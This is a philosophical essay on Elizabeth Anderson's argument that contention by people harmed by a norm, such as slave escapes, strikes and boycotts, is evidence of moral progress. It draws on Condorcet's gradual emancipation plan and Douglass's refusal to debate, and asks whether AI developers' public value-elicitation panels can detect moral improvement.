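# Protest by Affected People as a Condition on Judging Moral Progress

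## Judging that a change in values is an improvement

Moral progress is a change in a society's norms or values that makes them better. The abolition of slavery is the usual example. Philosophers disagree about how to distinguish such a change from the mere replacement of old convictions with new ones, and about who is well placed to do so. Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that people who benefit from a norm and can enforce it tend to find it just, and that they learn otherwise mainly when the people it harms refuse to go along with it. She said that this activity "has to come from below" in an interview for the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018).

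Her argument concerns history, chiefly that of slavery, but it also bears on how some AI developers now ask members of the public about their values and use the answers to decide how their systems should behave. At least one group of researchers directly asks participants which of two values is wiser.

### Norms, and what it means for them to improve

A moral norm is a rule about how to treat other people that the members of a society expect one another to follow, and that they enforce by blame, exclusion or law. Anderson means the rules that people in an actual society hold one another to, rather than abstract principles. Most people absorb these rules in childhood and follow them without much thought. John Dewey (1859–1952), the American philosopher whose pragmatism Anderson develops, regarded customs as shared habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*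 explains that, on this view, a habit can persist after people have forgotten the reason for it.

*Trust the Process* (Sauer, 2025) discusses the critical theorist Rahel Jaeggi's observation that until fairly recently people regarded corporal punishment as unobjectionable and even good for the child. Now they frown on it, and a parent who does it may be committing an offence. The norm used to permit hitting children, and in some households more or less required it, but now forbids it.

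Calling a change in values progress means only that the new norm is better than the old one. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, uses votes for women as an example. A person can call equal suffrage progress and still criticise the remaining inequalities between men and women. Anderson likewise calls abolition unequivocal progress but adds that the work is unfinished, citing the American criminal justice system.

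The blog also distinguishes "narrow" moral progress, which is a change in moral attitudes, from "wide" moral progress, which is any morally welcome change, such as a fall in child mortality, whatever its cause. A vaccine can bring about such a fall without anyone changing their view of what they owe to children. Anderson's question is about the narrow kind.

### Why approval proves little

Citing people's present approval of a change in values to show that it was an improvement begs the question, because it assumes that the new values are better, which is what the argument is meant to prove. In a country where a norm against hitting children has taken hold, most people will say that the change was an improvement, but they will say so because they hold the new norm. Their great-grandparents, judging by the old norm, might have said that parents who never hit their children had gone soft.

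In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) asked how we can know that humanity learned something when it came to reject slavery, without presupposing the beliefs we now hold. The belief that people have a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus during the nineteenth century, and most people today see that change as moral learning. Anderson did not doubt that slavery was wrong. She wanted to know what justifies that confidence, since a good answer might also help us judge changes that are recent or still in dispute.

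An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a society has changed a norm and its members have absorbed the new one. They will probably approve of it whether the change was for the better or for the worse, because absorbing a norm largely consists in coming to approve of it. Where approval is about equally likely in both cases, it leaves the odds of progress roughly unchanged. Surveying more people gives a more exact figure for the level of approval, but it does not make approval better evidence of progress.

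Sauer rejects the sceptical version of this worry. The sceptic argues that if we had grown up in imperial China, we would have been as convinced that foot binding had a point as we now are that it is senseless. One of Sauer's two replies is that societies have not moved equally in both directions between old and new norms. He knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back, and he proposes a test in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, which is to ask which arrangement people who have tried both prefer. This has some force, though less for changes that take several generations, where few people live long under both norms and those who hold the new one raise everyone who comes after.

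His other, more fundamental reply is that many old practices had the approval of only a small elite, whose opinion historians, writing in shorthand, have presented as the opinion of an age. When people say that "they" thought slavery was fine two hundred years ago, that leaves out the slaves and the many other Southerners who wanted slavery abolished. If Sauer is right, it is useful to know who approved of an old norm and what their relation to it was.

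An affected party is a person or group whose life a norm governs or burdens, whether or not they had a say in it. Enslaved people were affected parties in the gravest sense. The norm on corporal punishment affects parents, whose conduct it governs, and children, who are hit. Hardly anyone consulted the children in either period.

### Judging by outcome and judging by process

One way to assess a change in values is by its outcome, using some standard of what is good or right to decide whether the new norm is better than the old one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Progress*, Dale Jamieson avoids choosing a single moral theory by starting from clear cases. He argues that any plausible measure of progress must count certain changes as improvements, including the abolition of slavery, the reduction of poverty and the empowerment of marginalised groups. Quite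 different moral theories can agree on these cases. Jamieson concedes that his list may still reflect the liberal culture of his own time.

That concession matters when the cases are less clear. A post on the Blog of the APA cites a 2020 Pew Research Center study in which 94% of respondents in Sweden and 7% in Nigeria said that society should accept homosexuality. Growing acceptance of gay people looks like obvious progress to most Swedes but not to most Nigerians. The post objects to letting each society's majority settle the matter for that society, because the standing of gay Nigerians, who face long prison terms and mob violence, would then depend on the opinion of the people around them.

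The post treats wide agreement on a moral claim as good evidence, though further findings can overturn it. It compares this to agreement on where a café is. How much such agreement is worth depends on how people came to it. Agreement about the café is worth something only if the people who agree have walked past it. If they all got the address from the same mistaken leaflet, their number would add nothing.

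A process criterion judges a change in values by how it came about, not by whether we like the result. Similarly, an auditor checks the receipts and additions in a set of accounts without knowing beforehand what the total should be.

Some philosophers define progress partly by the process that produces it. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) say that an architect who alters a plan at random and happens to hit on a better house has not made progress in designing it. Similarly, in *What Is Moral Progress?*, the opening part of their book on the subject, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell reserve the fullest sense of the term for changes that improve people's moral capacities or come about through the use of them. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, instead treats the process as evidence of progress. She argues that when learning or discovery changes norms, we have reason to think the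 outcome is progress, and that this reason does not depend on our preferring the outcome. On her approach, which fits the definition of progress given above, a norm could improve by luck, but we would have less reason to believe that it had.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell name conditions that make the process of judging a change in values more reliable. People need good factual information, including about the consequences of living by the norm. They also need a debate open to other points of view, some knowledge of how norms have changed before and what the alternatives are, and safeguards against predictable biases. Sauer, however, doubts that philosophers can or should avoid judging changes by their substance.

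Anderson picks out two processes, bias reduction and experiments in living. She models the first on the double-blind drug trial, in which neither the patients nor the researchers who assess them know who received the drug and who received a dummy pill. We can see that this method is more reliable than asking doctors who hope the drug works, even if we don't know whether it does. Moral judgement needs comparable techniques, she argues, because the people with the most power to impose rules on others will tend to produce rules that suit themselves. The technique she stresses most is contention, her term for practices by which people complain about a rule, demand its change and disrupt its ordinary operation. She claims that judgements formed with this technique, like the results of a drug trial, deserve more confidence than those formed without it, but may still be false.

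In an experiment in living, people test a norm by living under it and seeing whether those concerned can accept the results. Anderson takes from Dewey the idea that a value judgement contains a prediction, roughly that whoever acts on it will find the consequences worth having. People can test that prediction by acting on the judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who loves ice cream but discovers that it gives her stomach aches. After weighing the alternatives, she settles on a lactose-free kind, a change of judgement that came from experience and that argument from first principles could not have produced.

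When a society tries out a norm, one group may bear the consequences while another decides whether the trial went well. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, therefore holds that such experiments are more likely to correct systematic bias when all affected parties can take part in designing and interpreting them. She studies the systems of paid labour that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. Freed people contested the terms of their work, and she concludes that they won more freedom than the theoretical arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them.

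Both methods rest on Anderson's broadly contractualist view that the principles of right and wrong are those that everyone could will together. On this view, right and wrong depend on what people can accept. That is partly a matter of fact, and philosophers, a small and unrepresentative group, cannot discover it by reflection alone. When people who live under a rule refuse it, their refusal is direct evidence against the rule. A moral realist, who thinks that moral truths hold whatever anyone accepts, need not treat the refusal as direct evidence, but could still value it as a check on the judgement of those who benefit from the rule.

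### Asking the public which values are wiser

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, answer questions on which people's values differ, so their makers have to decide which values will shape the answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) says that the values these models express tend to reflect a limited part of society. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide because, according to its report *Collective alignment* (2025), no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, also hope that values gathered widely enough will carry a collective wisdom that an individual user may lack.

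A survey puts the same questions to many people and compares or counts their answers. A value-elicitation panel is a group of people questioned about their values so that the answers can guide how an AI system behaves. For example, in a follow-up to its first study, OpenAI had participants rank possible answers to a prompt and then rate six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10. Klingefjord and his co-authors had a chatbot interview each of 500 Americans about what matters in a given situation. They then asked participants which of two values was wiser in that situation and combined the judgments into a map they call a moral graph.

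The researchers chose those 500 people as a representative sample, matching a population on listed traits such as age, sex and party. This improves on the older practice that Klingefjord and colleagues criticise, in which a few paid contractors compare a model's answers. But a representative sample includes each group in proportion to its size, however strongly a norm affects it. A group that makes up 2% of the population supplies about ten of 500 participants, and a sample of adults includes no children, even when the topic is whether to hit children.

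Klingefjord and colleagues call a set of values legitimate when the people affected by the model recognise and endorse it. But a widely used model affects nearly the whole public, while a particular norm may harm only a few people, who may have little in common with the rest of the panel.

When most members of a panel call one value wiser than another, they are expressing approval, and people tend to approve of norms after they change, whether or not the change was an improvement. Can a panel drawn from the general population detect moral progress, or only the arrival of a new majority? And if societies have learned that their norms were wrong chiefly because the people those norms harmed made it impossible to carry on as before, can a survey show that norms are wrong by asking people what they think?

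## How power distorts moral judgement

Nobody can live for long without other people's help, so people constantly make claims on one another, for help or at least for protection from harm. When those claims conflict, people appeal to rules of justice and hope others will freely accept them. Anderson (2024), in *A Epistemologia da Justiça*, the Portuguese translation of a 2020 article, describes the feelings that keep such rules in force. People whose claims go unmet get angry, the offender often feels guilty, and bystanders side with the victim. Children learn this early, when an adult interrupts their game and insists that they pay attention to someone else's interests. Anderson regards the child's response as respect in its most basic form.

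The people under a master dare not show anger at his demands, and he can force them if they refuse, so his experience gives him little evidence of which of his wishes are also rights. Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, traces this part of Anderson's argument to Dewey's psychology: people who can enforce their demands without answering to anyone find it extraordinarily hard to distinguish what they want from what is right.

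Anderson thinks the same thing happens to groups. Moral bias here means this systematic distortion of moral judgement, which comes chiefly from holding power without having to answer for it. People with this bias may be sincere. Many slaveholders, for example, truly believed they were doing right.

### Keeping the principle and changing the facts

When a moral principle gets in someone's way, it is usually easier for them to believe something convenient about the facts than to drop the principle. Anderson draws on research by Dan Kahan, who studies how political loyalties affect factual beliefs. Democrats and Republicans in the United States disagree more about whether letting people carry concealed guns raises or lowers the murder rate than about whether public schools should allow prayer. Both sides think that murder is bad, since otherwise they would not argue about the murder rate. Kahan's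 explanation is that many defenders of gun carrying see themselves as protectors of their families, so they take the claim that more guns mean more murders as an insult and discount the evidence for it.

These findings support the idea that people distort facts to fit a position they already want to hold. But the findings concern group loyalty, which the weak feel as well as the powerful, so they do not show that power makes the distortion worse.

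Experiments on "moral wriggle room" come closer, because one person controls what another gets. In the basic design, a player chooses between two payments. One gives the player slightly more but may leave an anonymous partner with much less, and the player can press a button to find out for free whether it does. Many players don't press it and take the larger payment. Players choose selfishly more often in this version than when the experimenter tells them what the partner will receive. It seems that some people will take money at a stranger's expense as long as they don't have to know about it. The philosopher Kai Spiekermann, whom Tam cites among writers on power and bias, has applied the idea to racial discrimination.

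The players have power over a stranger for a few minutes, with little money at stake, and the experiments vary what they know rather than how much power they have. The results also don't show that anyone's idea of fairness has changed, since a player who avoids the information may still know what would be fair. They do make it plausible that people avoid inconvenient knowledge even when it is free, and a slaveholder had much more to lose from such knowledge than these players do.

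He also had a ready-made explanation for what he would see. Anderson argues that sympathy naturally extends to any being that suffers, and that babies show concern for others in distress before they have learned who belongs to their group. An unjust arrangement therefore usually needs an ideology, a set of beliefs and practices that stops people from responding with sympathy. For example, those in charge can keep people helpless, which invites contempt, and then describe the helplessness as part of their victims' nature.

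White abolitionists could make the same mistake. After emancipation, whites saw food production fall and freed people refuse to work long hours, and many concluded that former slaves were unfit for freedom. In Anderson's account, as Tam summarises it, freed people were growing a wider range of crops to feed themselves, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. The whites who called them lazy admired men who worked for themselves, but did not recognise the same ambition in a Black farmer who refused to work for a planter.

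### Condorcet on women and on slaves

Nicolas de Condorcet (1743–1794), a French philosopher, campaigned against slavery when few established thinkers did. He also argued that women should have equal rights immediately. In her interview with the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Anderson contrasted this with his plan for the enslaved, most of whom would have waited decades for their freedom. He proposed this delay even though he admitted that slavery violated their rights.

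Condorcet set out the plan in a book of 1781, and Bergès reconstructs his reasoning in *Slavery, the French Revolution and Condorcet's Childhood Argument*. Condorcet held that no one could acquire a right over another person's liberty, that slave owners were criminals, and that nobody owed them compensation for their losses. But he also held that society could withhold rights from people if there was "a kind of certainty" that they would use those rights to harm themselves or others, as it does with young children. He argued that slavery had damaged its victims so badly that this exception applied to them. If they were freed at once, he thought, they might take revenge on the planters or roam the mountains as bandits, and the planters might attack them in turn.

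Under Condorcet's scheme, children born after the law passed would go free at 35, and those under 15 when it passed would go free at 40. Anyone older could choose at 50 to stay with their master or move to an institution that would feed them. Condorcet calculated that no one would be left in lifelong slavery after fifty years. Pitts and Suarez (2026), in *Cugoano, Condorcet, and Abolition on the Eve of Revolution*, put complete abolition under the plan at seventy years. They also report that Africans brought to Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, died on average within eight years of arriving. Few of them would have lived long enough to make the choice.

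Condorcet's 1790 essay on women's rights answers a very similar argument, that women, however clever, did not act on reason. He replied that they acted on their own reason, which differed from men's because the laws had given them different interests. He wrote that it was as reasonable for a woman to attend to her looks as for the Athenian orator Demosthenes to train his voice. Bergès points out that this reply applies equally well to slavery, since someone at the mercy of a man with a whip may have good reason to seem childish and helpless.

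Condorcet therefore applied the same principle in both cases but relied on different factual premises. In both, he blamed subordination for behaviour that other people held against the subordinated. He asked what purpose the behaviour served when women showed it, but took it as proof of incapacity in the enslaved. He wrote that Black people were in general "very stupid", though he blamed their masters for it. His own test required something close to certainty, and he had little more than speculation. That speculation was particularly weak for children not yet born, whom slavery could not have damaged already. In his preface he regretted that enslaved people would never read the book, which also meant they could not correct it.

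Other abolitionists saw the problem with waiting. In 1824, the British writer Elizabeth Heyrick compared gradual emancipation to keeping a sick person in a plague house until they had learned to enjoy fresh air. If slavery had caused the damage, prolonging it was unlikely to repair it. Condorcet's premise could also be used to defend slavery. In May 1791, France's National Assembly declared that enslaved people were in a state of "prolonged minority" and used this as a reason to keep slavery with no end date.

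It is less clear that Condorcet confused his own wishes with what was right. The narrator of the Prindle episode says that Condorcet feared for the economy and for the slaveholders' fortunes. But he wanted the owners to receive nothing, and Pitts and Suarez say he was convinced that emancipation would be economically workable and even good for the nation. Tam reports that he did not base his case for delay on economics. Anderson blames both his privilege and his isolation from the enslaved, and isolation seems to explain more. He argued against men's power over women even though he was a man himself. Bergès suggests that when he wrote about women, he had in mind highly educated ones from the privileged classes. The enslaved, by contrast, were strangers to him.

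Some scholars read the timetable more charitably, as a concession to what was politically possible, and in the same book Condorcet called immediate abolition the only method that strictly satisfied justice. The essay on women came nine years later, after a revolution had begun, so the comparison is imperfect. However, Bergès finds no later text in which Condorcet changed his mind about the enslaved people's capacity for adult reasoning.

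Quobna Ottobah Cugoano, who had been a slave in Grenada, published a book in London in 1787 that demanded immediate abolition, though his own plan was partly gradual. Owners would have to lighten everyone's work at once, but only people who had been enslaved for at least seven years and knew something of Christianity would go free straight away. Even so, seven years is much shorter than the thirty-five in Condorcet's plan. An anonymous French translation appeared in 1788, and Pitts and Suarez argue from new evidence that Condorcet was probably responsible for it. The bookseller's catalogues named him as the translator after his death, and the preface mentions a friend of his who knew Cugoano. They call the attribution provisional. If it is right, Condorcet helped a former slave to argue publicly for a more radical policy than his own, and Anderson goes too far in treating him as unable to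 imagine that enslaved people could teach Europeans about justice.

### Why shared principles did not settle the American debate

Condorcet was an abolitionist. Anderson's *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015) concludes that the usual methods of moral philosophy mostly failed in the United States against people who defended slavery outright.

Slaveholders did not want to be slaves, but they could accept the Golden Rule, to treat others as you would want them to treat you, and dispute how it applied. We do not think that a parent breaks the rule by refusing to obey a small child, because we consider what the child needs as well as what it demands. Someone who believed that Black people could not look after themselves could similarly say that, in their position, he would want a kind master. A believer in slavery could also accept that all people were equal before God, but hold that equal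 souls had different places on earth. Neither principle could be used to condemn slavery without a factual premise, and the two sides disagreed about that premise.

Imagining oneself in the other person's place runs into the same difficulty, because the slaveholder brings his own beliefs with him. He may picture himself, with his education and his pride, in chains, and then object that a slave doesn't feel it as he would. Or he may picture what he takes a slave to be, and end up with the opinion he started with. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Anderson described moral intuitions about imagined cases as a kind of rehearsed decision. Even real decisions, made carefully and with good information, often surprise us once we have to live with them. She thinks a rehearsal deserves even less trust, especially when the person rehearsing will never face the choice.

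Philosophers often recommend a more thorough method, reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. This guarantees consistency, but people can reach consistency from a bad starting point. In Anderson's view, the method did not clearly favour the abolitionists, because white abolitionists shared many of their opponents' premises, including the authority of the Bible and beliefs about racial inferiority.

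Two ministers, Francis Wayland of Rhode Island and Richard Fuller of South Carolina, debated slavery and the Bible in letters that they published in 1845 as *Domestic Slavery, Considered as a Scriptural Institution*. Wayland held that slavery was wrong always and everywhere. Fuller asked whether it was a crime in all circumstances, and a single case permitted in scripture would be enough to show that it was not. According to *The Problem of Moral Progress*, moderate antislavery Protestants such as Wayland could not find an argument against slavery itself in the literal text of the Bible, and claimed instead that it had been acceptable in biblical times and had since become a sin.

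This episode is more favourable to reflective equilibrium than Anderson's verdict suggests. The moderates did adjust their beliefs, keeping the judgement that slavery was wrong and giving up the orthodox view that what scripture once allowed must remain allowed. But nothing in the method required them to give up that view rather than the judgement. A slaveholder who preferred to keep the orthodox view and drop the judgement could end up just as consistent, and he would also keep his slaves.

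### Slaves, wage workers and escapes

Some defenders of slavery based their case on a factual claim that anyone could check, that slaves were happier and better treated than the "wage slaves" of the North. A Northern employer could dismiss his workers when trade was bad, but they said a planter would not turn out his slaves when the price of cotton fell. George Fitzhugh, a Virginian writer, was one of the best-known defenders of this view.

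It measured welfare by owners' reports of food and security. Condorcet had recognised that such reports were unreliable. Bergès recounts his comparison with horses, whose owners think they treat the animals well even as they cut them with spurs and eventually sell them for meat. The owner judges the treatment and gives little weight to the horse's signs of pain. Northern workers could at least speak for themselves, and Anderson cites their answer that they did not want to be slaves and wanted to keep their wages and decide how to spend them.

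Her main evidence is that slaves continually escaped north, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. If slaves had really been better off than free workers, few of them would have had a reason to run. The lack of movement south is weaker evidence than it looks, because white workers had reasons of race and status to avoid slavery even if it had fed them better. The escapes are much harder to explain away, because the people who fled had experienced slavery themselves and accepted great danger to get out of it.

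On Anderson's contractualist view, an escape from slavery is also a refusal of the rules, something a welfare statistic could not be. She interprets smaller acts, such as breaking tools or leaving the plantation without a pass, in the same way. One such act might have many motives, including hunger or anger at a particular overseer, but a steady pattern across thousands of people is hard to reconcile with the contentment that owners kept describing in many books.

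### What argument can still do

A critic could say that Anderson expects too much of argument. True claims tend to have better evidence and to stand up better to questions, so over many debates argument should favour truth, even if it never converts the people with most to lose. Pressure has no such tendency, because people can organise for a bad cause as effectively as for a good one. Many countries also have laws that protect animals and small children, who never organised a protest, so somebody must have persuaded the people in power.

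Anderson accepts part of this. In the earlier *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), she agreed that social movements are not progressive in themselves, after Cushing remarked that the gun lobby had learned the abolitionists' methods. She also credited John Stuart Mill with arguing in Parliament for votes for women when other members practically laughed at him. But she doubted that this was enlightenment from above. She said that Mill was riding a wave of popular democratisation and that Harriet Taylor had played a critical part in converting him to feminism.

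Anderson's best reply is in a passage that Tam quotes from the 2015 paper, where she wrote that the powerful "won't really listen to reason" until they can no longer routinely enforce their desires. Truth has an advantage in a debate only if both sides have to answer each other. A slaveholder could lose every argument with an abolitionist and still keep running his plantation. On this view, the purpose of pressure is to make the powerful take part in argument, not to replace it.

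The reply works less well for animals and children. Anderson's theory has room for them, since any suffering being can arouse sympathy and other people can make claims on its behalf. But if advocates won protections for them mainly by persuasion, then people with power do sometimes listen without being forced to. That is consistent with a narrower thesis, that argument is least reliable where the listeners benefit from a norm and face no consequences for ignoring its critics. The planters were in that situation, whereas most people who vote for a law against beating horses give up much less. Even the narrower thesis assumes that self-interest is the obstacle, and Tam argues that people may know a practice is wrong and still go along with it because their group expects them to.

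Condorcet and his allies argued against slavery in France throughout the early 1790s, but the legislature kept it. Then slave uprisings in Saint-Domingue led France's commissioners there to decree abolition in the summer of 1793, and the National Convention in Paris confirmed it in February 1794. Napoleon restored slavery in 1802 without general resistance. Pitts and Suarez connect this to the abolitionist movement's shallow roots in French society, which suggests that the revolt had changed the law faster than it changed most French people's views.

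## What contention is and what it could teach

The revolt in Saint-Domingue forced Paris to make a decision. Anderson believes that resistance can also show people that they were wrong, which is different from forcing them to act differently. She has in mind contention, which combines a complaint about a rule, a demand to change it, and interference with its ordinary operation.

Contention differs from argument and testimony mainly because it interferes with the rule it opposes. An argument gives listeners reasons but leaves the rule in force while they think. Testimony tells them what happened to the speaker. People who contend often use both, as escaped slaves did when they published accounts of their lives, but an audience can listen to either and change nothing. In her interview with the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Anderson gives the example of Southern defenders of segregation, who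 were happy to set aside a table and let people talk forever.

A voter chooses among the options that existing rules offer, and all votes count equally, even those of people whose lives a rule ruins. Voting can still be contention where the law forbids it. Susan B. Anthony voted in Rochester, New York, in 1872, when women had no right to vote, and a court convicted her. In deliberation, people exchange reasons to decide something together, which works only if they accept each other as participants. Mere force needs no reasons, as when a robber disrupts a shopkeeper's business without claiming that any rule is unjust.

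### A petition, a strike, an escape and a riot

A petition contains a complaint and a demand, but it barely interferes with anything. The slave trade could continue while Parliament received a million signatures against it. In large numbers, petitions can disrupt a legislature's business. The US House of Representatives received so many against slavery that from 1836 to 1844 it set them aside without debate. It also matters who signs. Most of the Britons who petitioned against the slave trade were white, so Tam describes their campaign as at best a representation of slaves and not contention by them.

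A strike usually has all three parts, and the strikers interfere by withholding the labor that the rule requires them to supply. However, some strikes are ordinary bargaining. Workers who want a 3% raise may accept the rules under which they and their employer settle wages, in which case they are not contesting a norm.

Escape from slavery is a harder case for the definition. It interferes with slavery, but a fugitive makes no demand and hopes nobody will notice. Anderson still counts escape as contention, treating it as a declaration against the regime. This stretches the word "claim", since a declaration normally has an audience. It seems better to call a single escape a refusal, and to say that escapes become contention when they form a pattern others can recognise or when fugitives speak publicly about why they fled.

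A riot is obviously disruptive, but it may not be clear what the people in it are objecting to. In 1992, after a jury acquitted the police officers charged with beating Rodney King, thousands of people protested in the streets of South-Central Los Angeles. Over the next several days there were also arson attacks, looting and assaults. Someone who shouted at the police about the verdict was contesting how the law treated Black people, but someone who looted a store may have only wanted the goods. Anderson's examples include rebellion, so violence alone doesn't put an act outside the definition. Whether an act fits depends on whether the people involved are objecting to a rule and whether others can tell which one.

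Anderson accepts that the definition doesn't require the cause to be good. White Southerners who blocked school doors to keep Black children out were complaining about a rule, demanding a change and disrupting the rule's operation. So if contention produces moral knowledge, it must do so through something more specific than disruption.

### Five ways to learn from contention

Anderson's writings and Tam's account of them suggest five ways this could happen. A single act may work in one or more of these ways.

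1. Contention can inform other people of harms they did not see. In the French Caribbean and the American South, as Tam recounts, slaves ran away, broke tools and defended themselves against their masters' violence, and the unrest made the authorities take notice of how badly the masters were behaving. They responded with limited rights, such as Saturday afternoons off and a formal way to complain of abuse. Contention can also correct people who have noticed a harm but misunderstood it. White abolitionists tended to object to slavery's cruelty and to the poverty it caused, and thought they owed slaves pity and protection. Black abolitionists replied that the aim should be full political and legal rights. A pamphlet could have conveyed much of this information. What disruption mainly adds is an audience, since people who benefit from not knowing have little reason to read the pamphlet.

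2. Contention can show that people do not in fact accept a rule. For just over a year from December 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, refused to ride the city's segregated buses, after which it was hard to maintain that they were content with them. Anderson thinks that one or two objectors prove little, but that hundreds of thousands who organise together are strong evidence that a rule is not one that everyone could will. The reverse doesn't hold, because people may keep quiet out of fear. Refusal also can't settle the matter alone. Slaveholders refused abolition firmly enough to fight a war over it, so someone still has to compare what each side would lose under the rule that it rejects.

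3. The cost of contention can show how much a matter weighs with those who take part. Opponents of votes for women in Britain often said that most women did not want the vote. From 1909, suffragettes in prison went on hunger strike, and prison staff fed many of them by force. A woman with only a mild preference for voting would have eaten. Their suffering was good evidence of how strongly they felt, but weak evidence about women who never joined them, and people have also suffered willingly for terrible causes. Cost can mislead in the other direction too. A family that lives from one week's wages to the next may be unable to afford a strike against a rule that harms it badly.

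4. Contention can demonstrate capacities that the powerful have denied. Tam quotes Anderson's view that the oppressed must show their capacity and worthiness "in deed and not only words". About 180,000 Black men, many of them former slaves, served in the Union army in the American Civil War, which was difficult to square with the claim that Black people were unfit for freedom. A long boycott is evidence of a quieter kind, because people have to raise money, arrange transport and keep thousands of participants together. Such evidence disposes of a false excuse for denying people their rights. It can't be what gives them those rights, because someone too ill to fight had just as strong a claim not to be a slave.

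5. Contention can make the powerful answer to the people they harm. During the civil rights movement, Black protesters occupied roads and boycotted stores in the South until the authorities began to negotiate. Officials who had been free to ignore criticism from Black residents now had to reply to it, or at least to bargain with the people who made it.

### Answering to someone

The philosopher Stephen Darwall uses an example to show what is distinctive about having to answer to someone. If a man is standing on your foot, you could tell him that it hurts and hope he feels sorry for you. A bystander could give him the same reason, and he could have thought of it himself, because pain is bad whoever mentions it. You could instead demand that he get off because he has no right to stand there. That reason depends on your authority to make the demand, and if he ignores the demand, he fails to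 give you something he owes you. Darwall calls such reasons second-personal. Second-person accountability means answering to a person who has the standing to demand it.

Reasoning about a person is different from having to answer to them, even when the reasoning goes well. A planter might study nutrition, conclude that his slaves need more meat and give it to them. He has thought about their interests and perhaps improved their lives. But he chose which interests to consider and when to stop, and no slave could tell him that he had asked the wrong question. If he had to answer to them, they could reject his account of their needs and reopen the matter after he thought it was settled. He might also learn that they were people he owed an answer, which is a large part of what slavery denied.

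Disruption doesn't guarantee accountability of this kind. Carbonell (2019), in *Social Constraints on Moral Address*, distinguishes a demand that merely has an effect from one that the listener understands as a demand. A sharp tone may frighten a toddler into stopping without the toddler understanding that it has done anything wrong. Adults who can understand a demand may also fail to hear it as one if they don't think the speaker is entitled to make it.

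Carbonell's main case is Lia Lee, a child of Hmong refugees from Laos, who had severe epilepsy in California in the 1980s. Her parents sometimes changed or stopped medicines that did not seem to work or had troubling side effects. Without warning them, her doctor asked a judge to place her in foster care, and the authorities did not send her home for almost a year. When officers came for her, her father threatened the interpreter, who was also Hmong, but did not protest to the officers. Later, after Lia had suffered a brain injury, hospital staff tried to tell him that they thought she was dying. He thought they meant that they were going to kill her or wanted her to die. He grabbed her and made for the stairs, pulling out her feeding tube. He meant to blame the staff for their callousness, but they thought he was irrational and possibly dangerous.

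The father's silence on the day the officers came is a reason not to treat a lack of protest as consent. Carbonell thinks the father expected his objections to get nowhere. In the hospital he disrupted the staff's routine, and they noticed but did not recognise this as an accusation. The case shows that people can react to a protest without answering the protester. It doesn't isolate the effect of power, because the language barrier and very different ideas about illness explain some of the misunderstanding.

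### When the debate is part of the problem

Yaure (2018) argues in *Deliberation and Emancipation* that being reasonable can backfire on people who are trying to end their own oppression, so better debate may not be the remedy. In political philosophy, being reasonable means offering reasons that others could accept and responding seriously to theirs. Yaure bases his argument on two Black abolitionists, Frederick Douglass and Martin Delany.

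According to Yaure, defenders of slavery could exploit reasonable debate in two ways. They treated whether Black people belonged to the moral community as an open question for inquiry to settle, while using their power over Black people to fix the result. They also said that a Black speaker's right to take part depended on the answer, so letting him argue would beg the question. A Black abolitionist who joined the debate on these terms helped make the question look open and still had no secure place in the debate.

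In a speech on 5 July 1852, Douglass told a mostly white audience that he would not argue that slavery was wrong. He pointed out that they had already declared that a man was entitled to liberty, and that "where all is plain there is nothing to be argued". Yaure interprets this as a strategy in which Douglass asserted his membership in the moral community instead of submitting evidence for it. Delany was more pessimistic, and thought that a society organised around slavery would treat even such a declaration as one more premise to debate.

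Yaure claims only that reasonable debate can be counterproductive, and he doesn't present refusal as the only approach Douglass took in those years. He also accepts that rebutting a prejudice with evidence may be worthwhile if it would weaken the prejudice. But his argument raises a problem for the fourth item on the list above. He compares examining a claim that some group is inferior, even to refute it, to a discriminatory airport security check. The guards insult a traveller by singling him out, even if they then clear him. Black soldiers who proved their fitness for freedom were likewise meeting a standard that nobody applied to white men.

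Refusing to comply has an advantage over debate because it doesn't require anyone's permission. A slave could run away without first establishing his standing to object. Yet Delany's worry applies to actions as well as words. In 1851 the New Orleans physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that slaves who ran away had a disease he called drapetomania. Planters could then treat every escape as a symptom of the fugitive's illness and ignore what it implied about slavery.

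### From anger to a claim

People who contend often have to discover what is wrong before they can get others to see it, and that discovery may begin with anger. The psychologist Carol Gilligan called anger the bellwether of oppression. Friedrich (2024), in *The Bellwether of Oppression*, asks how people could learn from a feeling that they are oppressed. If people became angry only when someone broke a moral principle they already held, their anger might draw attention to the offence but would not reveal anything new.

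Friedrich therefore starts with something simpler, the rage of a person whose money has disappeared into a vending machine. In his view, anger is basically a response to having one's aims blocked, together with a sense that one could force the obstacle aside. It signals that things can't go on as they are, but not whether the world or the angry person should change. People also get angry when they lose an unfair privilege. A man who expects to be served first, for example, may be furious at having to queue.

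To turn anger into a judgement about injustice, people have to explain what caused the anger. Friedrich discusses the writer bell hooks, who felt a murderous rage towards a white man sitting next to her on a plane. She traced the rage through a series of racist incidents that day and over her life, and to the social conditions behind them, rather than asking whether it was in proportion to what he had done. Similarly, women in feminist consciousness-raising groups came to understand their aversion to individual men's advances as a response to sexual harassment, a practice that institutions sustained. Friedrich calls this understanding an achievement because it takes both analysis and political struggle, and he denies that oppressed people acquire it automatically.

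If Friedrich is right, protesters' anger is good evidence that something has blocked their aims, but only an explanation can show whether others ought to have respected those aims. The protesters can give that explanation themselves, so it doesn't have to come from a theorist.

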